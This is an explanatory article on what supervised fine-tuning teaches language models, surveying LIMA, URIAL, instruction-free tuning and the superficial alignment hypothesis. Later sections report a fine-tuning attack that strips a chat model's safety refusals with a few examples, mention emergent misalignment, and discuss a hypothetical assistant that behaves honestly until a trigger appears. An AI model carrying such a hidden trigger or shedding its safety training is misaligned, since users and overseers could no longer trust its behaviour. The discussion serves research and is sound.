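# What supervised fine-tuning transfers: style, skills, knowledge and behaviour, and the data each needs

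## What supervised fine-tuning is and what it could transfer

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that already predicts text, collect prompts paired with good responses, and train the model to give those responses a higher probability. A single set of examples may include a polite tone, a method for solving equations, the name of a drug, and a habit of refusing dangerous requests. Researchers disagree about which of these the model learns and how many examples each requires.

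### From base model to assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Pretraining produces a base model, and for the leading models it takes tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study from the AI company Thinking Machines.

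A base model continues text rather than answering questions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. The model may well have the answer stored, but nothing in its training makes it answer.

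Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining, and SFT usually comes first. SFT takes far less computation than pretraining. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) cites figures for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, whose SFT used 4.9 petaflop/s-days against 3,640 for pretraining, or about 0.13% as much. SFT sets have since grown a great deal. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model whose SFT set has 9.01 million examples, with 27 billion response tokens to learn from. Mathematics and coding-agent work make up 19% of the examples but 49% of the tokens.

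Reinforcement learning (RL) normally follows SFT. The model writes its own attempts at a task, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, or from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Rufus-Air goes through SFT, six stages of RL and then RLHF. *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, has preference tuning between SFT and RL, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

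SFT usually comes first because RL can only reinforce what the model already sometimes produces. In Verma's first run, the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet make a usable attempt. SFT is not strictly necessary, though. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with RL directly from a base model, and its accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

SFT can also give a model far more outside information than RL can. Thinking Machines estimate that an SFT example supplies information roughly in proportion to its number of tokens, while an RL attempt supplies about one bit, however long it is. For instance, an SFT example can contain a name the model has never seen, but RL can reinforce that name only after the model guesses it.

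Practitioners describe what SFT does in different ways. Verma says that SFT teaches form and that judgment has to come from RL. Chang and colleagues call SFT a stage that builds capability, but they also write that it "elicits" much of the model's capability. This is a weaker claim, because eliciting an ability means getting the model to use one it already has.

### The loss and one step of training

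SFT uses the same objective as pretraining, next-token prediction, with one change: only the tokens of the response count. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the prompt supplies context but no training signal of its own. For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$. Those earlier tokens come from the example, even where the model would have written something else. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gives probability 1 costs nothing, a token at 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and there is no upper limit. (Many implementations divide the sum by the number of tokens, which leaves the proportions within a response alone.)

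One training step computes this loss on a batch of examples, works out how a small change in each weight would alter it, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. At its output, the model gives each candidate token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the derivative of the loss with respect to these scores. If the correct token has probability $p$, the step raises its score in proportion to $1-p$, so a correct token already at 0.99 gets almost no increase. The step lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.

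In this example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the training response is "Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra". The probabilities below are invented but plausible for a base model.

| Token | Probability (invented) | Cost in nats | Push, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| question | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| ! | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| The | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
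| capital | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| of | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Australia | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Canberra | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The total loss on the response is 5.57 nats. "Great" accounts for 70% of that and "Canberra" for 4%. So the example mainly trains style, specifically opening with a compliment. It teaches little geography because the model already gave "Canberra" a high probability.

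Suppose the question is about a country founded after pretraining ended, and the model gives the name of its capital a probability of 0.0001. The loss on that one token is 9.2 nats, more than on the rest of the response combined. But the push on its score is 0.9999, barely more than the 0.98 on "Great", and the compliment may recur in thousands of examples while the new capital appears in one. A high loss on a fact therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. Training on many unknown facts can also make a model more likely to make up others.

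The same weights compute every prediction, so a training step on one example also changes the model's output on prompts that were not in the batch. This spillover allows SFT to do more than memorise its training examples. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) studies how its influence accumulates from step to step.

Real models resemble the Canberra example fairly closely. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues took responses from assistant models and checked how the matching base model ranked each token. Across 1,000 test prompts, 77.7% of the tokens were already the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. In three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens had shifted further than that. These were mostly words such as "Great", "However" and "Here", while the words that carried the facts mostly had not shifted.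 The result became a main piece of evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that training a base model to be an assistant selects a format for abilities it already has. But the models were small and from 2023, and counting tokens gives a greeting the same weight as the one word that determines an answer.

Loss is also spread unevenly across the tokens in long reasoning examples. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that about 55% of these tokens had a loss below 0.1 nats before fine-tuning, which means the model already gave each of them a probability above 0.9.

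The loss weights every token equally, regardless of its importance. In a set of legal questions that Heimann and Jacob (2026) examine in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, citations take up 81% of the loss weight and answers only 5%, because citations are long. Giving answers, citations and connecting prose equal weight raised one model's score on the facts it had trained on from 0.65 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. Ruan and colleagues trained models on only the tokens that mattered most in correct mathematics solutions. To find them, they replaced tokens one at a time and kept those where every substitute they tried led to a wrong final answer. They kept less than 12% of the tokens, yet Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over eleven benchmarks reached 59.2%, against 52.8% with ordinary SFT. So when a model fails to learn something from a set of examples, the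 examples may still have contained it, but easier tokens may have made up most of the loss.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, instead freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, whose product $BA$ is added to $W$ as a correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium SFT sets but falls behind once the data exceed what the added matrices can hold. Much of the research on SFT uses LoRA, so when a large body of facts fails to transfer, one possible cause is that the correction is too small.

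### Four kinds of transfer and their tests

A model that does better after SFT may have improved in style, skills, knowledge or behaviour, and each kind of improvement takes a different test to detect.

Style and format are the tone, length, layout and order of a response. To test whether a fine-tuned model's advantage is one of style, we can rewrite the base model's answers in the fine-tuned model's manner, keep the content the same, and compare again. If the advantage disappears, it was one of style. For example, removing "Great question!" from the Canberra response would not make the answer less correct. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard benchmark for formats that a program can check. It has around 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words. Rufus-Air scores 95.4%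 on it, which leaves little room for improvement. IFBench is newer and harder, and models still differ in their scores on it. It has 58 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

Many studies instead report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The judge, a person or another model, responds to both style and content, so a win rate can rise while accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, stays the same. For example, during the last training stage of Rufus-Air, the model's win rate in creative writing rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, while its accuracy on a hard web-search test went from 37.2% to 37.1%. That stage used RLHF, but the same measurement problem applies to SFT.

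A skill is the ability to solve new problems of a given kind, and researchers test it by measuring accuracy on problems that were not in the training set. The classic benchmark is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) describe in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has 7,500 school-level word problems for training and 1,000 for testing, and gives credit only for the final answer. Human writers composed each problem individually, because a model could rely on memory if a test problem shared a template with a training problem. Copies of test problems in the training data would have the same effect, so Chang and colleagues removed 4,187 examples that overlapped or nearly overlapped with their benchmarks. Old GSM8K results are a poor guide to what newer models can do. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need ten quadrillion parameters to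 solve 80% of the problems with fine-tuning alone. Qwen3-8B, with about eight billion parameters, solved 84% before Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned it.

Knowledge consists of facts the model can state and use when they are not in the prompt. A model's ability to repeat a training sentence is weak evidence that it knows the fact, so a test should vary the question, for example by asking which country has a given city as its capital, or where a new ambassador to that country should look for a flat. Heimann and Jacob cite earlier work which found that a model can retrieve a fact when questions vary in this way only if training presented the fact in enough different wordings and formats. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found that models learn facts stably but slowly, and that facts take up a good deal of a model's capacity.

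Behaviour is what a model tends to do or refuse to do across situations, including ones unlike its training examples, so a test of behaviour has to include such situations. For example, a model might be fine-tuned on chats in which the assistant admits a mistake after the user points it out, then tested on a coding task in which it deletes the wrong file and no user is there to complain. If it reports the deletion, it has learned a general tendency to admit mistakes, whereas a model that admits them only in chat and only when challenged has learned just the pattern in its examples.

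### Where the kinds overlap

These categories can overlap. Lin and colleagues count safety disclaimers and words like "sorry" and "cannot" as stylistic tokens. But under the tests above, a "cannot" at the start of a refusal is behaviour, because it determines whether the user gets an answer and no rewording could remove it without changing the content.

Examining the model's internals has not settled what fine-tuning transfers either, at least so far. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of a small model on four separate tasks and compared its internal activations before and after. The activations stayed more than 96% similar, but when Chopra broke them down into interpretable features, the similarity in a late layer fell as low as 0.56. The changed features involved tone, layout, reasoning and safety, and some were unrelated to the task.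 Part of that drop may come from the tool used to extract the features, which was built for the model before fine-tuning.

Step-by-step reasoning is the hardest case to classify because it is both a format and a skill. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions with the working written out, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%. The working is like formatting in that an editor could delete it from a finished response and the answer would still be right. But writing it out also helps the model solve new problems, because each step becomes input for the next.

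Some of that gain needs no training and can be elicited with a prompt. In an experiment that Türkoğlu recounts, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a model of 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The improvement appeared only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more, so the same prompting might not have helped a model the size of Cobbe's. Still, the base model with a good prompt is a fairer baseline for any claim that SFT has taught a skill, because a comparison with the base model alone would exaggerate what training added.

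## Style and format

Style and format need less data than anything else SFT can teach. About a thousand good examples will teach a base model to write like an assistant, and researchers have produced much of the same effect with a prompt, with training on unrelated tasks and even with three handwritten rules. However, many recent base models were pretrained on some assistant-like text, which makes it harder to tell how much the examples contribute.

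### A thousand examples

The best-known evidence comes from *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples totalling about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from community websites, including highly rated Stack Exchange answers and wikiHow articles, wrote another 200 themselves, and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all kept to the style of a helpful assistant. Many of the handwritten responses, for instance, acknowledge the question before answering it.

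"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 test prompts. Crowd workers saw two responses to the same prompt and chose the better one or declared a tie. LIMA won or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had been through RLHF. It did better than Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned from the same base model but on 52,000 examples.

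These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won the other 57% of comparisons outright. The test also didn't measure accuracy. The result is therefore good evidence that LIMA's responses had the format of a good assistant's, but much weaker evidence that its skills or knowledge came close to GPT-4's.

The format carried over to new kinds of request. When Zhou and colleagues graded 50 of LIMA's responses by hand, 44 met the requirements of the prompt. They also graded 20 responses to prompts unlike any training example, such as a request for a stand-up comedy routine, and 16 of those did.

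Loss was a poor guide to style in LIMA's training. The model's loss on unseen Stack Exchange answers rose during training, which normally means that a model is memorising its examples, but the quality of its responses kept improving. A likely explanation is that a model can settle into one good way of answering without getting better at predicting the exact words of somebody else's answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to choose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

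LIMA's 1,000 training examples each had one prompt and one response, and the model struggled with longer conversations. In six out of ten test conversations, it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the training set and retrained from the base model. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The change is large, though the test covered only ten conversations. The first version could already refer back to earlier turns some of the time, so the dialogues probably brought out an ability the base model already had.

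The training set also included 13 examples in which the assistant refuses all or part of a harmful request and explains why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something that would "look natural" into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

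It isn't clear how much of the 80% came from the 13 examples, because Zhou and colleagues give no figure for the model without them. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA 7B, a smaller base model from the same family, refused about half of a set of harmful requests without any fine-tuning. Refusing is also more a behaviour than a style. A model that refuses requests that sound harmful and helps with the rest may have learned little more than what a refusal looks like.

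### Getting the style from a prompt

If fine-tuning on a thousand examples mostly changes the style of a response, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues came to this idea after finding that 77.7% of an assistant model's tokens were already the base model's first choice.

For these counts, they gave the base model the prompt and the assistant's response up to each position. They called the position shifted if the assistant's next token was not among the base model's three most likely tokens. The shifts were largest at the start of a response. After roughly the first five tokens, the assistant's token ranked better than fifth on average.

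This method makes the base model look more like an assistant than it is. At every position, the base model is given the assistant's preceding words, and a response that begins "Thank you for asking! The" is easy to continue in the same manner. On its own, the base model might never have started such a response. Even a small number of differences can also be hard to get right. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weak chess engine that may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, though working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

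A more direct test is to prompt the base model and see what it writes. Lin and colleagues built URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that goes before every user's question. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three example questions with answers written to restate the question in a friendly way, list points where a list makes sense, and finish with a short summary. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factuality, and ChatGPT scored their safety. The table gives the average scores.

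| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Fine-tuned version from the same developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples mattered a great deal. With plainly written examples and no description of the assistant, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18. Its factuality score rose from 3.56 with this plain prompt to 4.16 with URIAL, even though URIAL doesn't supply the facts the questions ask for. Perhaps the fuller format led the model to use more of what it knew. But the responses with URIAL were also more than twice as long, and GPT-4 may have given them credit for looking thorough.

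Safety improved even more. Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 with the simple template and 4.29 with URIAL, which includes an example about a user who wants to torture a friend among its three. With eight examples, the safety score reached 4.97, but the scores for helpfulness and depth dropped slightly.

URIAL did less well in later tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested it on more base models with MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. On the first turn URIAL was competitive, but it matched the developers' fine-tuned versions only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, which Lin and colleagues had also used. It did much worse on the second turn, possibly because its examples contain no conversations. LIMA had the same weakness before its training data included the 30 dialogues.

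### Training without instructions, or on a single task

Instruction tuning normally trains a model on requests paired with responses. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the pairing is necessary by fine-tuning two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on LIMA's 1,030 responses with every prompt left blank. A judge model then compared each model's answers with those of the same base model tuned on LIMA with the prompts included, adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons and OLMo-7B won 43.7%, while the untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

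The base models could evidently match responses to requests already. Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of requests and checked whether the model gave the right response a higher probability than the response to the other request. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after tuning on LIMA. But the base model gives both responses a low probability compared with other continuations, such as another question. Training on responses alone makes responses in general more likely, and the model matches them to requests using what it learned in pretraining.

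Hewitt and colleagues then used even less suitable training data, fine-tuning the models on one narrow task at a time. The table shows their win rates against the version with ordinary LIMA tuning.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
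| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| GSM8K word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| LIMA responses, prompts left blank | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |

In every case except chess, the models learned to answer requests in general and mostly kept the narrow format to the task they had trained on. The model trained on poems replied in ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. The model trained on GSM8K used the notation of its training examples for similar problems, but on most other requests it only added four hash marks and a number at the end. After training on chess, the models answered nearly everything with a chess game, perhaps because the opening moves are so predictable. None of these models won more than about 30% of the time, so varied examples of good responses still made a large difference.

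Hewitt and colleagues also got a base model to follow instructions with no training at all. They wrote a set of rules that gives every token a score, turned the scores into probabilities, and multiplied these by the base model's own:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a candidate for the next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first of the three rules makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer. The second changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it lowers the scores of "I" and "We", which the base model often used to begin a needless refusal. The third penalises tokens that the response already contains.

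With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after training on poems or mathematics. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule about ending responses, 14.3% without the rule on repetition, and 16.3% without the 15 token changes. This suggests that a good part of answering like an assistant is ending the response at the right point. The rules contain no facts and don't depend on the request, so the content of the answers must have come from the base model. However, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the rules by hand on a separate set of prompts, and they say that only one of the three sample responses they print is a good answer.

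### What larger training sets add

A thousand examples may be enough to teach style. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found that whether a larger set added anything else depended on the fine-tuning method. They trained Llama-2 and other models on general instruction sets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and measured token shifts using Lin and colleagues' method.

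LoRA fine-tuning shifted tokens only a little, mostly in the first 5% of each sentence, on openings such as "However" and style words such as "typically". Training on 52 or 326 times as many examples didn't noticeably improve the responses. Full fine-tuning shifted tokens of every kind throughout the sentence.

The larger changes did not make the models better. GPT-4 rated a LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples as more factual and more helpful than a fully fine-tuned one trained on 326,000. The fully fine-tuned models tended to borrow phrases from training examples on loosely related subjects. One response about the largest and shortest words in English contained material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. In a sample of made-up phrases from these models, human experts traced 87% to such training examples, compared with 13.9% for LoRA.

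Style itself caused some of the errors. After full fine-tuning on LIMA's long, detailed responses, Llama-2-7B often started with correct facts and then invented more to fill out the answer. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the responses and trained the model again on the shorter versions. It scored higher on factuality and helpfulness, though its answers had less depth. The length of the examples can affect accuracy because a model trained to write long answers will write them even when it has little correct information about the subject.

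These results don't show that LoRA can only learn style. Ghosh and colleagues studied single exchanges and general-purpose data, and they note that training for a particular domain, or on step-by-step mathematics, may work differently. They also used the same learning rate for both methods. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and a rate that suits full fine-tuning may be too low for LoRA. This choice of learning rate may explain some of the difference, especially as Thinking Machines saw no such gap on small and medium SFT sets.

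### Prior exposure to assistant responses

All these experiments treat the base model as one that has learned only from ordinary text. Many recent models have also learned from instruction data, which developers often add in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), studies have found that when instruction data makes up about 1% of the training samples, the model needs much less instruction tuning later.

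OLMo 2's mid-training pool contains 17 billion tokens from FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions, according to the data list reproduced in *OLMo-Detect* (2026). That is more than 20,000 times as many tokens as LIMA's whole training set. The successor model was exposed more directly to assistant output. *Olmo 3* describes a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens, of which about 8 billion are synthetic reasoning examples, including traces from other companies' models such as QwQ and Gemini.

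In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template or instructions. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate of answering, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that it is close to a pure base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when given only the question, but 23.8% when given four worked examples first. Liu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining included questions joined directly to their answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also attributes the way Qwen2.5 base models follow instructions to synthetic data in pretraining. If a thousand examples turn a model like this into a good assistant, we learn very little about how much data a model needs to learn the format from scratch.

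The objection is weaker against LIMA itself. Meta collected the web text for LLaMA before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the model can't have copied ChatGPT's style. The refusals that Kissane and colleagues collected are consistent with this. Two newer base models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, often refused in much the same words as a chat model, while LLaMA 7B's refusals were short and blunt. But LLaMA's pretraining text included many forum questions with helpful answers, which closely resemble assistant responses.

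Much of the assistant style may come from human writing of this kind. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activations of fine-tuned models that corresponds to their assistant persona. When researchers steered the matching base models along this direction, the models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. The association with being an AI seems to come later, in post-training. However, both base models date from 2024, so their training data may also have included some assistant text.

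Models trained only on historical text allow a cleaner test. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained TypewriterLM, a model of about seven billion parameters, on books and records from before the First World War. They repeated LIMA with 1,000 single exchanges and 30 dialogues. To keep out modern language, they limited each response to words from a historical source passage and common function words. However, Claude wrote the instructions for the single exchanges.

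TypewriterLM fine-tuned on the small set of 1,030 examples won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model whose developer had fine-tuned it on responses from modern models. A second version, fine-tuned on 287,860 examples, won 42.0%. The small set also helped the model use knowledge it already had. The base model gave correct information about 6.1% of 576 events from before its cutoff, compared with 20.5% after fine-tuning on the small set and 20.3% on the large one. When the answer also had to include the right year, the large set did better, at 6.2% against 3.6%.

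About a thousand examples were enough to teach a general manner of answering, but not to teach the model to meet specific format requirements reliably. On the IFEval prompts that a historical model could reasonably handle, the version fine-tuned on 1,030 examples did significantly worse on all four measures than talkie, a larger model with a cutoff of 1930. The version fine-tuned on 287,860 examples did significantly worse than talkie on only one.

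talkie needed more than SFT to get there. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, first fine-tuned it on prompts and responses that they had made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used preference training with Claude as the judge, during which its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Some modern style came in along with the feedback: an earlier, smaller version came out of this training speaking in lists.

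Neither project isolates the effect of prior exposure, because historical models also have less and poorer text to learn from. Luo and colleagues' base model scores below GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, on all three standard benchmarks they used, although one of the gaps is not statistically significant. This weakness may explain why the fine-tuned model has trouble with exact instructions. Levine and colleagues have already built most of what a better experiment would need, including a "modern twin" of talkie trained on recent web text with the same architecture and amount of computation. Researchers could fine-tune both models on the same thousand examples, then remove assistant transcripts from the web text, retrain the twin and repeat the comparison. This would show how much of the modern model's advantage comes from having seen assistants before.

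## The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues argued from LIMA's success with crowd workers to a general claim about language models, which they named the superficial alignment hypothesis. They use "alignment" to mean all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They wrote that "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". According to the hypothesis, alignment mostly trains the model to give helpful answers, which are one of the many kinds of text it can already produce.

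The hypothesis is hard to test in this form because Zhou and colleagues don't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". They do give a more concrete consequence, which is that if alignment is largely about style, a developer could "sufficiently tune a pretrained language model with a rather small set of examples". But *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a critical forum post, points out that "sufficiently" is vague too. For example, LIMA responded safely to 80% of sensitive prompts, and the hypothesis gives no threshold for deciding whether that is enough.

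### The argument and its premises

The argument from LIMA to the hypothesis has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A small set of examples is enough to produce responses that people like.
2. So small a set cannot carry much knowledge or skill.
3. People prefer the responses of more capable models, so their preferences are a sign of capability.
4. The capability behind the responses must therefore have come from pretraining.

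LIMA's results with crowd workers support the first premise fairly well. The main complaint in the forum post was that LIMA reported no benchmark results alongside the preferences.

A thousand examples also can't carry much knowledge. LIMA's training set had about 750,000 tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 learned from 5.93 trillion tokens in the main stage of its pretraining, nearly eight million times as many. It puts the post-training data for the Olmo 3 models at 45 billion tokens, 60,000 times the size of LIMA's set. The hypothesis is about alignment in general, but LIMA tested it with an unusually small amount of data. Even if a thousand examples add almost nothing to what a model knows, post-training on more data might add more.

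A small dataset can also greatly change a model's behaviour without adding knowledge. Earlier researchers had undone a model's safety training with as few as ten examples. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) repeated an attack from that work on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The share of its responses to a set of harmful requests that got the worst possible harmfulness score rose from 0% to 96%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 46.5% to 46.6%. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones, also changes behaviour out of proportion to the data.

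The forum post raises the opposite worry, that a few examples may determine less about a model's behaviour than they seem to. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including dishonest and malicious ones. A thousand polite, helpful responses can't rule out a dishonest assistant, because one that behaves well until some trigger appears would write the same responses as an honest one. This is a fair objection to the idea that a small dataset can guarantee good behaviour, but, as a reader of the post replied, the hypothesis doesn't include such a guarantee. The argument also gives no reason to think the deceptive character was likely to begin with, and examples that fit both characters equally well don't change their relative odds.

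The weakest premise is that preference tracks capability. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared the preferences of language-model judges with direct measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and found no correlation. The judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy or safety. LIMA's main judges were people, but the same problem probably applies to them. On a sample of LIMA's comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, almost as often as crowd workers agreed with each other (82%). Research on imitation models has also found that a confident style misleads crowd workers about accuracy.

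Developers have run into the same problem. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, quotes a note from Alibaba's Qwen team, which found that preference tuning improved its models' results with human judges but lowered their benchmark scores. Olmo 3's developers chose a version of their model that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over the versions that did best on chat benchmarks.

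Chen and colleagues tested LIMA's data directly by comparing several base models with versions tuned on it, measuring accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Llama-2-7B rose from 3.7% to 5.8%, and Llama-2-13B from 6.6% to 11.4%. But Mistral-7B fell from 22.4% to 1.4%, and a Qwen model with three billion parameters fell from 63.8% to 49.1%. For all four models, the developer's own chat version beat the base model. Some of the drop may be an artefact of scoring, because Chen and colleagues took the last number in each response as the answer, and a chatty response can end on some other number. The models were also much smaller than the original LIMA model. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that tuning on LIMA reliably brings out the mathematics a model already has.

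Without the premise about preference, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a model can learn the format of a good assistant from little data. The hypothesis could still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments that measure accuracy.

### Four claims under one name

Vergara-Browne and colleagues sort the evidence offered for the hypothesis into three views. On the data view, alignment is superficial because a few examples are enough to adapt a model. On the parametric view, it is superficial because only a few of the model's weights have to change. On the inference-control view, it is superficial because a prompt such as URIAL can adapt the model without changing any weights.

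All three are about how easily a developer can adapt a model, whereas the hypothesis as Zhou and colleagues worded it is about where the model's abilities came from. People now use the name for at least four claims: that fine-tuning adds no new knowledge, that it adds no new skill, that a few examples are enough to reach the best performance fine-tuning can give, and that only a few parameters need to change. Any of these can be true while another is false.

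Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", so their claim about knowledge can still hold if a model learns a few new facts from fine-tuning. Without the word "almost", a single new fact would make the claim false. The interesting question is how many facts fine-tuning can add, and with what drawbacks.

The claim about skills is harder to make precise, because whether a skill is new depends on how hard somebody looked for it in the base model. If a base model solves a type of problem once in five attempts and fine-tuning makes it succeed every time, most people would say that training elicited the skill. If the base model had succeeded once in a hundred thousand attempts, the same description would be technically correct but not very informative. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) bases the distinction on a model's "accessible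 support", the responses it can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling and search. The paper calls training elicitation if it makes these responses more frequent, and creation if it adds new responses to the set.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that SFT pushes a model's distribution of responses towards that of the examples. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the change it aims at is the ratio

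$$w(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's probability for the response and $p_{\text{demo}}$ is its frequency among the examples. When $w$ is 5 or 50, it makes sense to describe training as turning up something already there. As $p_0$ approaches zero the ratio grows without limit, and the description stops being useful. Li and Liu conclude that SFT is not elicitation by nature. It depends on where the examples came from, and examples from a stronger model or a long search may contain solutions that the base model would practically never have written. They put most instruction following, formatting and style on the elicitation side.

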